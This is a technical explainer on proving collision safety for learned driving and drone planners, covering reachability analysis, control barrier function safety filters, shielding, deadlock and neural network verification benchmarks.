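The method starts from limits on how each road user can move. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² and doesn't reverse will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further along its lane after one second. After three seconds, the range is 6 to 44 metres. The program computes such a range for each short time interval, adds the length and width of the vehicle, and marks the resulting area as possibly occupied. The learned planner's path is acceptable if the car following it never enters a marked area and can stop where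 no marked area reaches it.

The areas grow so quickly that a car could hardly move if it had to avoid them for long. Developers limit the growth by checking only until the car has completed a backup manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. They also assume that other drivers obey certain rules, such as staying in their lane and roughly within the speed limit. If a driver visibly breaks a rule, the program can drop that assumption and compute a larger area. This protects the car against a driver who has already started to speed, but possibly not against one who suddenly crosses the centre line.

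### A game against the worst case

Set-based prediction computes the other vehicles' movements without considering how the car might respond as they move. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability includes these responses by treating the encounter as a game in which one car tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause it.

Let $x$ be the position and motion of two vehicles relative to each other, and $\ell(x)$ the clearance between them beyond the required minimum, so that $\ell$ is negative in a collision. Car $i$ chooses its controls $u_i$ and car $j$ chooses $u_j$, with car $j$ able to react instantly to car $i$. The value of the game is the smallest clearance that will ever occur if both play as well as possible:

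$$V(x) = \max_{u_i}\,\min_{u_j}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(x(t))$$

If $V(x)$ is positive, car $i$ can avoid a collision whatever car $j$ does. Car $j$ can force a collision from any state where $V(x)$ is negative. These states form the backward reachable set, which is the worst-case version of the states where a collision is unavoidable.

A computer finds $V$ by working backwards from a final time $T$, at which $V(x,T)=\ell(x)$. With $g$ for the rate at which the relative state changes, the equation is

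$$\min\left\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u_i}\min_{u_j}\nabla V\cdot g(x,u_i,u_j)\right\}=0.$$

The first expression ensures that the value never exceeds the current clearance. The second applies when the closest approach is still to come. The value then stays constant as long as both cars play optimally, because neither can improve the outcome.

The main practical advantage is that a vehicle may do anything while $V$ is positive and has to take the optimal evasive action only when it reaches the boundary, as Shih, Rai and El Ghaoui describe in *Learning-based Initialization Strategy for Safety of Multi-Vehicle Systems*. In simple cases, the boundary has a known formula. For two cars in one lane, the game yields the RSS following distance without the response time, since the front car's most dangerous move is to brake as hard as it can.

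### Why the computation fails for many cars

Most encounters have no such formula, so the computer stores $V$ on a grid of states. The car model described earlier has five variables per car. With a coarse grid of ten values per variable, two cars need $10^{10}$ grid points, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Three cars need $10^{15}$ points, or 8,000 terabytes. The 16 cars at the roundabout have 80 variables and would need $10^{80}$ points, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Using relative positions and headings saves only three variables.

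Shih and colleagues report that standard Hamilton-Jacobi computation handles at most two vehicles, and that earlier researchers reached three only by adding a higher level of decision rules. Shih and colleagues knew of no reachability method with a guarantee for four or more freely moving vehicles unless vehicles could be removed from the scene. Neural networks can approximate $V$ in more dimensions, but someone must then prove that the approximation is safe.

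Computing $V$ for two cars and applying it to each of the 120 pairs at the roundabout is a shortcut that can fail, because a vehicle may be able to escape from each of two others separately but not from both at once. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) explain this problem in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. Suppose a car has a stationary vehicle ahead and a lorry approaching fast from behind. It could avoid the first by braking and the second by accelerating, but it can't do both. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner, and how to find all of them without solving the full problem is an open question.

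RSS avoids this conflict by dividing responsibility between vehicles. A car has to brake for vehicles ahead but never has to accelerate for those behind, so it can calculate the required braking for each vehicle separately and apply the strongest. At the roundabout, each car needs only 15 such checks. The drawback is that the car with the lorry behind it brakes and has to rely on the lorry to brake too.

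### Worst-case, rule-abiding or cooperative

Assumptions about other vehicles matter at least as much as the choice of method, as the worked example at 15 m/s shows. In the cooperative case, the car ahead announces its braking by radio within 0.1 seconds and never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the maximum for the car behind.

| Assumption about the car ahead | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Worst case: it can stop instantly | 42 |
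| Rule-abiding: it brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 28 |
| Cooperative: it announces its braking and brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 3 |

Worst-case assumptions give the strongest guarantee because they don't rely on anyone's good intentions. Hamilton-Jacobi researchers often use them for aircraft and drones, which have more space, but on a road they make driving impossible. An oncoming driver who can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² needs less than a second to cross a gap of 1.5 metres, so under these assumptions cars travelling in opposite directions could never pass each other on a two-lane road. Even a parked car isn't safe from a driver who wants to hit it. Koopman and colleagues add that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would be permanently gridlocked.

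Mobileye and the companies behind IEEE 2846 favour assuming that other road users follow the rules, which lets traffic flow normally and resembles what human drivers expect of each other. This assumption fails when someone runs a red light, brakes unusually hard or walks into the road while looking at a phone, all of which are common causes of serious crashes.

Assuming that vehicles cooperate suits a connected fleet. Choi and colleagues compute $V$ for two vehicles that both try to avoid a collision, replacing the minimum over $u_j$ with a maximum. A state then counts as unsafe only if the vehicles cannot avoid a collision even by acting together, so they can operate much closer to each other. But the assumption is false if even one car has a human driver or runs different software.

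Lost messages are dangerous even if every car cooperates. Suppose two cars drive 3 metres apart, the radio fails, and the car behind needs half a second to detect with its own sensors that the car ahead is braking. It will hit the car ahead at about 2 m/s, although both brake at the agreed 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child, the impact speed is about 6 m/s. Switching to the 28-metre rule when the radio fails doesn't prevent the collision, because the cars are already too close. A distance of 14 metres would be enough to prevent a collision after the loss of any message, as long as the car ahead keeps to the agreed braking limit.

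## Enforcing the limit while the learned planner drives

A safety filter checks each action of the learned planner before the car carries it out, and changes any that would break the safety condition. If the filter can always find a safe action, its guarantee holds however badly the planner was trained. A common type of filter looks only one step ahead and can run out of safe actions because it starts to brake too late. Filters that check whether all the cars can still stop avoid this problem, and in simulation they prevented every collision. The strongest guarantee so far covers only connected cars that all run the same filter and share exact data without delay.

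### Three ways to change an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the methods into action masking, action replacement and action projection. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue, the planner would accelerate at 2 m/s², and the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or harder to stay safe. With masking, the program works out the safe actions first and the planner chooses only among those. With replacement, the program swaps the planner's choice for an action known to be safe, such as braking at 6 m/s². With projection, the program picks the safe action closest to the planner's choice, which here is braking at 1 m/s².

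Masking suits planners that choose from a short list of manoeuvres, because a program can test each one. It is harder with continuous speed and steering, where the safe actions form a region that changes at every step. Replacement needs only one safe action but can be abrupt. Projection changes the planner's chosen action least but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. All three methods need a model of how the vehicles move.

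In *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) apply replacement to a planner that can keep its lane, change left or change right. If the chosen manoeuvre is unsafe, the program tries the others, and if none is safe, the car makes an emergency stop. Xu and colleagues object that a later version of this method does not guarantee that the emergency stop is safe.

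### Checking that the cars can still stop

Model predictive shielding solves this problem by checking the stop before the car needs it. A state is recoverable if the backup manoeuvre, here full braking, brings every vehicle to a standstill from it without a collision. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the planner's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates full braking until everything has stopped.
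3. If nothing collides, it lets the car carry out the planner's action. Otherwise the car brakes.

If the cars start in a recoverable state, they always stay in one. The program accepts an action only if it leads to another recoverable state. If the program rejects an action, the cars brake in the way the previous check already covered.

The simplest version for several vehicles makes all of them brake whenever one is at risk. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead switches vehicles to braking one at a time. In its example, the middle one of three robots is about to hit an obstacle, so the program makes it brake. The one on the right would then run into it, so it has to brake too, while the one on the left can carry on. For 16 cars, this search needs at most 17 simulations per step, while testing every combination of braking and non-braking cars could take 65,536. However, the search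 may make more cars brake than necessary.

The tests covered 500 simulated runs with three or four robots and as many obstacles. With four of each and no shield, fewer than half of the robots avoided a collision. With either version of the shield, none collided. Switching robots individually often let about ten times as many reach their goals as making all of them brake. With three robots, almost as many reached their goals as without a shield, but with four, far fewer did. The space was very crowded, since each robot was a tenth as wide as the area. The method also needs a central computer with access to every robot's upcoming actions.

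### The filter as an optimisation problem

Control barrier functions (CBFs) are among the best-known tools for projection. Let $h$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the car ahead minus the required clearance. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a margin of 10 metres may shrink to 8 metres in one step and to 6.4 in the next, but it can never fall below zero. At each step, the filter looks for the control $u$ closest to the planner's choice $u_{\text{nom}}$:

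$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{such that the condition holds for every margin and } u \text{ is within the car's limits.}$$

The squared distance combines acceleration and steering, so the developer has to choose their relative weights. In Xu and colleagues' filter, changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² counts as much as changing the steering rate by 0.32 radians per second. If the conditions are linear in $u$, or the filter approximates them with linear ones, minimizing the squared distance is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a millisecond.

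In *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, Hegde and Bouroche describe how such a filter fits into a connected car. The learned planner makes a high-level choice, such as changing lanes or speeding up. A conventional controller turns this choice into acceleration and steering, and the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies the conditions. The cars decide in a set order because what is safe for one car depends on what the others do.

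The filter works only if a permitted control exists in every safe state. Otherwise $h$ is not a valid CBF, and *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the filter's success depends on $h$ being valid.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle covers 1.39 metres in each 0.1-second step. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the condition lets the margin shrink by at most a fifth per step, so the car may keep its full speed until about 7 metres remain. But it needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

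With 7 metres left, the filter allows the margin to shrink by 1.4 metres in the next step, so the car doesn't have to brake. One step later, with 5.6 metres left, the filter allows only 1.1 metres, so the car would have to slow from 13.9 to 11.2 m/s within a tenth of a second. This would take a deceleration of 27 m/s², almost three times gravity, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Even if the car brakes fully from this point, it hits the vehicle at about 40 km/h.

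The filter lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if it finds a safe action now, it will find one at every later step. Without this guarantee, the condition may hold at every step until a collision is unavoidable.

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the car brake earlier. The condition limits the speed to $\lambda h/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, so the car has to slow down at the rate $\lambda v/\Delta t$. Keeping this rate within 6 m/s² at 50 km/h requires $\lambda$ to be at most 4.3 percent. The car then has to start braking 32 metres before the obstacle, twice its stopping distance, and with 2 metres left it may go no faster than 0.9 m/s. This limit on $\lambda$ is correct only for a stationary obstacle, because the margin shrinks twice as fast if two such cars drive straight at each other.

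### A barrier function that covers the whole stop

Xu and colleagues' filter, the Backup-Horizon CBF, applies the same gradual condition to a different margin. Its backup manoeuvre is to brake fully to a standstill while steering along the centre line of the route. Each car's manoeuvre depends only on its own state and route, so the program can predict it whatever the other cars do.

The backup value $B$ is the smallest margin that would occur if all cars carried out this manoeuvre from now on:

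$$B(x_k) = \min_{t\ge1} h(\text{positions after } t \text{ steps of the backup manoeuvre})$$

There is one such value for each pair of cars and for each car's left and right lane boundary. The prediction runs until every car has stopped, which at 50 km/h takes up to 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. The filter then requires

$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

Suppose a car at 50 km/h would stop 4 metres short of a stationary vehicle if it braked fully now, but the planner's command is to keep its speed. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter lets this margin shrink to no less than 2 metres in one step. Keeping the speed for one step leaves 2.6 metres, so the filter allows it. Over the next four steps, it requires braking at roughly 0.4, 3.2, 4.5 and 5.3 m/s². Model predictive shielding would let the car keep its speed for two steps, then switch straight to full braking at 6 m/s².

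The proof of recursive feasibility starts from a state in which all cars can brake safely to a standstill. Braking is then a permitted action, because after one step the rest of the manoeuvre is what the filter already predicted, so the smallest margin can't have fallen. The filter therefore has at least one solution. Any permitted action keeps the backup value at or above zero, so the cars can again brake safely to a standstill, and the argument repeats at the next step. Braking satisfies the conditions for all neighbours and lane boundaries at once, so these conditions never conflict.

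### Dividing the spare distance between two cars

The condition for a pair of cars depends on what both do, but each car has to choose its action without knowing the other's. If both used up the same spare distance, they could end up too close.

At every step, all cars broadcast their states and routes. Each car in a pair computes both backup manoeuvres and finds the gap $d_t$ between the two cars at each predicted moment $t$. With $\varepsilon$ for the required clearance, the distance that the two cars may use up together is

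$$\eta_t = d_t - \varepsilon - (1-\lambda)B.$$

The cars divide this budget, $\eta_t$, in proportions that add up to one. Each car measures how far its action would move it towards the other along a fixed line, and that distance must not exceed its share. Together they use at most $\eta_t$, so at least $\varepsilon + (1-\lambda)B$ remains.

For example, if one car follows another at the same speed, their centres might be 20 metres apart, with a gap of 15.4 metres. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ metres and $\lambda = 0.5$, the budget is 7.65 metres. Xu and colleagues' formula gives 84 percent of it to the car behind, which may move its predicted braking path up to 6.4 metres closer. An even split would waste much of the budget on the car in front, which is moving away. The proof holds for any split, so the proportions affect only how freely the cars can move.

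A car has to do this only for vehicles it could reach before both have stopped. For two cars at 50 km/h, that means vehicles within about 47 metres.

The exact conditions are too complicated for a quadratic program, so the filter solves an approximate version and then checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails the check, the filter adds the conditions that the result broke and tries again, up to three times. If no retry passes, the car carries out the backup manoeuvre, which always passes. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how good the approximation is.

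### How the filters compare

Xu and colleagues tested the filters with ten policies deliberately taken from an early stage of training. They tested each filter in 60 runs of one simulated minute each, half on the training map and half on the other map. A run loses the guarantee if, at any step, full braking by all cars would no longer keep the required clearances. In a fallback, the filter makes a car carry out the backup manoeuvre.

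| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| One-step CBF, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 8.0 |
| Best one-step CBF from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – | 15.8 |
| Backup CBF with fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, earlier even split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
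| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, one central computer | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 80.6 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 |

The one-step CBF filters allowed collisions even though $\lambda$ was tuned separately for each CBF filter. Every collision with these filters followed a step at which the optimisation problem had no solution. The decisive difference was the length of the filter's look-ahead. The one-step filter allowed collisions even with exact vehicle shapes, whereas a version of the Backup-Horizon CBF with rounded, slightly enlarged shapes prevented them all.

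Two filters had no collisions but still lost the guarantee in some runs, which a test that counted only collisions would have missed. The even split from earlier work keeps each car away from the other's predicted braking path, which isn't enough when both cars deviate from their predicted paths. In the worst case, the predicted margin was −1.21 metres.

Shielding was as safe as the Backup-Horizon CBF and let almost as many cars reach their exits (1.18 per second, compared with 1.20). But each car made a fallback about once every 1.5 seconds on average with shielding, compared with once every 30 seconds with the Backup-Horizon CBF, so the new filter's advantage is smoother driving.

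The simulator moves the cars using the same equations that the proof assumes, so the absence of collisions mainly confirms that the software implements the theorem correctly. It is only weak evidence that real cars would avoid collisions.

When each car runs its own filter, computing time grows slowly with traffic, from an average of 3.3 milliseconds with two cars to 8.0 with 50. With 20 or more cars, a central computer that solves one problem for all of them takes longer than the 0.1 seconds available. The times for the separate filters apply only if every car has its own processor, and they don't include the time spent sending the radio messages.

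### A real roundabout without its human drivers

In the collision-free test on 115 km of recorded traffic, all 1,264 simulated vehicles ran this filter. Each started at the same time, place and speed as the human-driven vehicle it replaced and followed the same route. The median travel time fell by 14 percent, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Of the simulated vehicles, 2.0 percent stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8 percent of the human-driven ones. All the simulated vehicles reached their destinations, and the guarantee held in every run.

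About 90 percent of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the circulating traffic. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, and the simulated cars did so at 1.4 seconds. In one case, a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The filter has no right-of-way rules and permits any entry that it can prove collision-free.

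This behaviour would be unacceptable among human drivers. At 8.8 m/s, the European Union's formula for traffic with priority gives a minimum gap of 3.0 seconds, about twice what the simulated cars accepted. The shorter travel time depends on every circulating car receiving the message and braking in time, so it doesn't show what the planner could achieve in mixed traffic.

The ride was also much rougher than with human drivers. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high (3.66 compared with 0.94 m/s³), and neither the reward nor the filter penalises it. The policies had trained further on this roundabout before the test, so the test doesn't measure how they would perform on an unfamiliar one.

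### What the proof assumes

The theorem is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them are false on public roads:

- The cars move exactly as the model predicts. In particular, they can always brake at the assumed rate, and their tyres never slide.
- The guarantee applies only at the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart, so the corners of two crossing cars could in principle touch in between without the check detecting it.
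- Every vehicle is connected, runs the filter and shares its exact state and route.
- No message arrives late or gets lost. A position that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, 14 times the required clearance of 10 centimetres.
- All cars can stop safely at the start, and every vehicle that appears later leaves this possible. A car that pulls out of a driveway right in front of another breaks this assumption.
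- There are no pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues used only those parts of the recordings that contained nothing but cars and vans.

A developer could allow for some of these errors with larger clearances, but would then have to prove the theorem again with limits on braking, delay and position error. Human drivers are a harder problem, because the proof holds only if the other car keeps to its share of the budget.

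*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) relaxes two of these assumptions. Its cars share the road with human-driven vehicles, and its filter allows for errors in the measured positions and speeds by requiring the barrier condition to hold for the worst true state consistent with the measurement. For example, if a car ahead appears to be 10 metres away and the error is at most half a metre, the filter has to treat the distance as possibly 9.5 metres. In a driving simulator, the method had a higher share of collision-free runs than other methods. But the reward includes a penalty for cases in which the controller finds no solution, so such cases can happen, and the guarantee does not hold when they do.

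### When safety conditions conflict

The conditions in the Backup-Horizon CBF never conflict because all cars can stop. Air taxis in forward flight cannot stop, so they can still enter leaky corners, which are situations where avoiding one vehicle means hitting another.

Choi and colleagues reduce this risk with three layers of safety. The learned policy is meant to keep vehicles from getting close to several others at once. A second component picks the neighbour with the smallest safety margin. A CBF filter then corrects the vehicle's action with respect to that neighbour only.

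The first layer depends on a conflict range, the distance beyond which a vehicle can avoid another whatever the other does. This range is 1 metre for small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, and 1.4 km for air taxis that must stay 670 metres apart. If a vehicle has at most one other within this range, and the two can still avoid each other by cooperating, then a safe set of actions exists for the vehicle and its neighbours. During training, a vehicle is therefore penalised only if it has at least two others within the range and is getting closer to them. Not penalising encounters with a single vehicle keeps the policy from becoming overly cautious.

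This argument applies to one vehicle at a time. The evasive manoeuvres of its neighbours may interfere with each other, so the formal guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles. In simulations with eight drones, drones trained this way always kept the required distance, while those using two earlier methods were too close about 9 percent of the time.

The air taxis did less well. When 16 of them flew through two intersecting corridors, they were too close together 0.056 percent of the time with the new method, compared with 0.058 percent with a policy trained without any safety measures. The new method did cut the average travel time by a third, from 987 to 661 seconds. When the policy was trained with the filter but without the penalty for conflicts, the taxis were too close 0.129 percent of the time, so adding a filter to training doesn't necessarily make a group of vehicles safer.

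### Safe but stuck

A filter can maintain every clearance and still stop traffic completely. Suppose a car drives straight towards a parked vehicle and the planner keeps commanding it to go forward. The filter brakes the car to a standstill. The scene then stops changing, so a planner that always gives the same command for the same scene repeats that command forever. Two cars that each wait for the other can get stuck in the same way.

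Researchers have known about this problem for some time. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites two studies of CBF filters that can bring a system to rest in the wrong place. One of them also covers filters that make the system go round in circles. Recursive feasibility doesn't solve the problem, because its proof relies on the system being allowed to stand still.

Crude vehicle shapes make deadlock more likely. The smallest circle around one of the 4.6-metre cars is 5 metres across. Two cars represented by such circles would always count as colliding when they passed each other in lanes 3.5 metres wide, so neither could go. This is partly why Xu and colleagues use exact rectangles.

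A planner can learn to avoid deadlock, and Xu and colleagues' reward penalises it. All 1,264 vehicles reached their destinations, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that deadlock can't occur. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of vehicles that complete their trips and the longest time any vehicle stood still, as well as the number of collisions.

### Training with the filter switched on

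A filter can also prevent collisions while the policy is still learning, which matters if training continues on real roads. Xu and colleagues trained their ten unsafe policies further with the Backup-Horizon CBF switched on, and no collisions happened in any of the 20 training runs. With the filter switched off after training, the resulting policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre. Further training with the braking-based reward made collisions about as rare, but many collisions happened during that training.

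According to Han and colleagues, a backup controller that overrides the policy interrupts learning. Xu and colleagues avoid this by recording the action the policy chose and treating the filter as part of the simulated world. But if the filter turns requests for 10, 12 and 14 m/s into the same 8 m/s, all three get the same reward, and the policy can't learn which was the least bad. The researchers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the filter changes each action. After this training, the filter changed 6.1 percent of actions, down from 13.7 percent, and fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 decisions.

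A filter that prevents a policy from exploring can also make it too cautious. Choi and colleagues leave the filter off for the first half of training, then gradually increase the required distance. This is possible only in simulation, because the vehicles may collide in the meantime.

Developers can also use the barrier condition as a reward and leave the filter out of training. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, did this at a simulated intersection and then measured how much a filter would have had to correct the resulting policies. The figure was 1.3 percent for their best policy, compared with 1.9 percent for the best policy trained with a time-to-collision reward and 10.0 percent for the best trained with a distance-based reward. With good settings for both, the barrier reward had only a small advantage over the time-to-collision reward. Its main benefit was that it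 worked well with all the settings they tried. However, it used a short look-ahead, like the next-step reward that the braking-based reward later outperformed.

Making the policy safe by itself is worthwhile even with a proven filter, because the filter's guarantee no longer holds if the radio fails. The collision rate then depends largely on the policy's own behavior.

### Tests on real vehicles

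Xu and colleagues plan to test their filter in the laboratory but have so far reported only simulations. They cite a 2025 experiment with a filter that keeps a vehicle in its lane, but lane keeping doesn't involve coordination between vehicles.

Tests with several real machines have used drones. Choi and colleagues flew three small drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The drones finished in 13.0 seconds with the policy trained in layers, compared with 25.3 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others, and that drone missed a waypoint and had to go back. A single laptop ran all three policies, and cameras in the room measured the drones' positions, so the test didn't include errors from onboard sensors.

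Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2024) also report experiments with drones in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*. They train a policy for a single drone to reach its target, and an optimisation step then keeps the drones clear of obstacles and each other. Because the method allows for uncertainty in sensing and motion, it guarantees collision avoidance only with high probability.

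## Verifying the learned network itself

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in a given range. Tools can now prove narrow statements about single networks with millions of parameters. Proving that a vehicle stays safe while a network controls it is much harder, and tools can do this only for small networks, short periods and one learned controller at a time.

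A safety filter makes proofs about the network unnecessary for collision avoidance. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026), for example, a certified backup controller overrides a robot's learned motion, whatever method produced it. But a filter's guarantee ends when its assumptions fail, whereas such a proof would still hold without the filter.

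### One decision or a whole drive

The simpler kind of statement concerns the network alone. Let $\pi$ be the network, $O$ a box of observations (a lower and an upper limit for each input) and $Y$ the acceptable outputs. The claim is that

$$\pi(o)\in Y \quad\text{for every } o\in O.$$

For example, a developer might prove that the planner brakes at 4 m/s² or harder whenever a stationary vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. A car could satisfy this and still crash, because at 50 km/h it needs 24 metres to stop at that rate. The proof covers the planner's individual decisions, but doesn't establish that the resulting motion avoids a collision.

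The harder kind covers the closed loop, in which the network's action moves the vehicle, the movement changes the next observation, and so on. If $f$ is the vehicle model and $w_k$ a disturbance such as wind or a bump, the state evolves as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\ \pi(x_k),\ w_k).$$

The claim is now that $x_k$ stays in the safe set $S$ at every step up to a final step $K$, for every starting state in a box and every disturbance within a limit.

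### Bounding a network with two units

Most verification tools work by bounding what each part of a network can output. A very small network is enough to show the method. Its input $x$ is the number of metres by which the gap to the car ahead is too short, between −2 and 2, and its output $y$ is how hard the car brakes, in m/s²:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

Each $h$ is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The developer wants to prove that $y$ always lies between 0 and 1.2. This holds because $y$ is 0 while the gap is long enough, rises to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The output range of a large network isn't obvious from inspection, so a tool has to calculate bounds on it.

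**Interval bounds** track the range of each quantity separately. With $x$ between −2 and 2, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The lower limit combines $h_1=0$ with $h_2=1$, which would require $x$ to be both negative and equal to 2.

**Linear bounds** keep track of how both units depend on $x$. A straight line above the first unit and another below the second give

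$$h_1\le \tfrac12x+1,\qquad h_2\ge\tfrac12(x-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad y\le \tfrac12x+1-\tfrac12(x-1)=1.5.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, which doesn't happen with interval bounds. Similarly, $h_1\ge\frac14x$ and $h_2\le\frac14x+\frac12$ give $y\ge-0.5$. The range has shrunk from [−1, 2] to [−0.5, 1.5], but it is still too wide.

**Splitting** the input range at $x=0$ completes the proof. If $x$ is at most 0, both units output zero and so does the network. If $x$ is at least 0, the first unit outputs $x$, and the second has the tighter linear bounds $x-1\le h_2\le\frac12x$. Then $y\le x-(x-1)=1$ and $y\ge x-\frac12x\ge0$. In both cases $y$ lies between 0 and 1, as claimed.

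Large networks need many more splits. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce a billion. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance quickly. Good tools choose the slopes of the lines to reduce the number of splits. Each run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and an assessor shouldn't read a timeout as evidence either way.

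### Why the bounds widen in a loop

Suppose a controller removes half of the error in the following distance at each step. An error $e$ leads to a correction $u=e/2$ and a new error $e-u=e/2$. If the error starts between −1 and 1 metre, it will be within a millimetre of zero after ten steps.

Interval bounds put $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5 but do not account for how $u$ depends on $e$, so the new error appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. This range grows by half at every step, reaching 58 metres either way after ten steps.

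Linear bounds preserve the link, but they are inexact wherever a unit might switch on or off. For a unit whose input lies between $-w$ and $w$, the upper line passes $w/2$ above the true value at the switching point. A wider range of states therefore loosens the bounds, which widens the next range. This feedback can make the computed set grow without limit even when the real vehicle is stable.

The two common remedies are to treat several steps as one long calculation, instead of drawing a new box after each, and to split the starting box and verify the pieces separately. Both require a lot of computation. Treating a hundred steps with a 16-unit controller as one calculation means analyzing a network with 1,600 units, along with a hundred copies of the vehicle model. Splitting soon becomes unworkable with several cars, for the same reason as the grids used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

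### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for single networks. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It left only 209 unanswered, so it must have answered at least 191 of the 400 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

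The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. In a separate run on six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5 percent of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, and 14 percent of those about the hardest network. A planner's observations can vary far more than an image with slightly altered pixels, so these results don't show that a tool could verify a planner of the same size.

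One of the benchmarks comes from aviation and consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its ten properties concern single pieces of advice, so proving them all would not show that the aircraft avoid a collision.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although an AI coding agent wrote it in two months. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while a car's computer rounds its results. An assessor should therefore ask for a second, independent tool to confirm the result, or for a proof that a simple program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs,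 but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

The limits for closed loops are much lower. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and twelve tasks, in which no controller has more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers. The table shows a selection.

| Task | Controller's hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a braking car for 5 s | 5 layers of 20 units | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
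| Fly a robot with four rotors to a set height and hold it, 5 s | 3 of 64 | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Drive round an obstacle, 6 s | 2 of 64 | Two tools proved it for an ordinary controller, all four for one trained to be robust |
| Keep to a speed limit while docking a spacecraft, 40 s | 2 of 256 | No tool proved it for the full range of starting speeds |

The car-following proof shows how narrow such a result can be. The rear car starts at about 30 m/s, some 80 to 100 metres behind the other, and must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The car ahead brakes at about 2 m/s² and is still travelling at roughly 23 m/s after five seconds, when the proof ends. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the stop, harder braking or a car that cuts in.

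The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the computed sets grew out of control. One tool found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. There was no proof for another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, until one team cut each starting range to 40 percent of its original size. Because the task has four variables, that left less than 3 percent of the original set of starting states.

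Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. In the task of driving around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, which was trained on sets. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for verification before training starts.

One of the twelve tasks is about keeping two aircraft apart. The networks advise one pilot to climb or descend, while the other aircraft flies straight on. The result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond as well as on the networks. For a pilot who always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved two of four starting climb rates safe. For the other two, they found cases in which the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically, which the task forbids. For a pilot who always picks the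 worst permitted acceleration, only one starting rate is safe.

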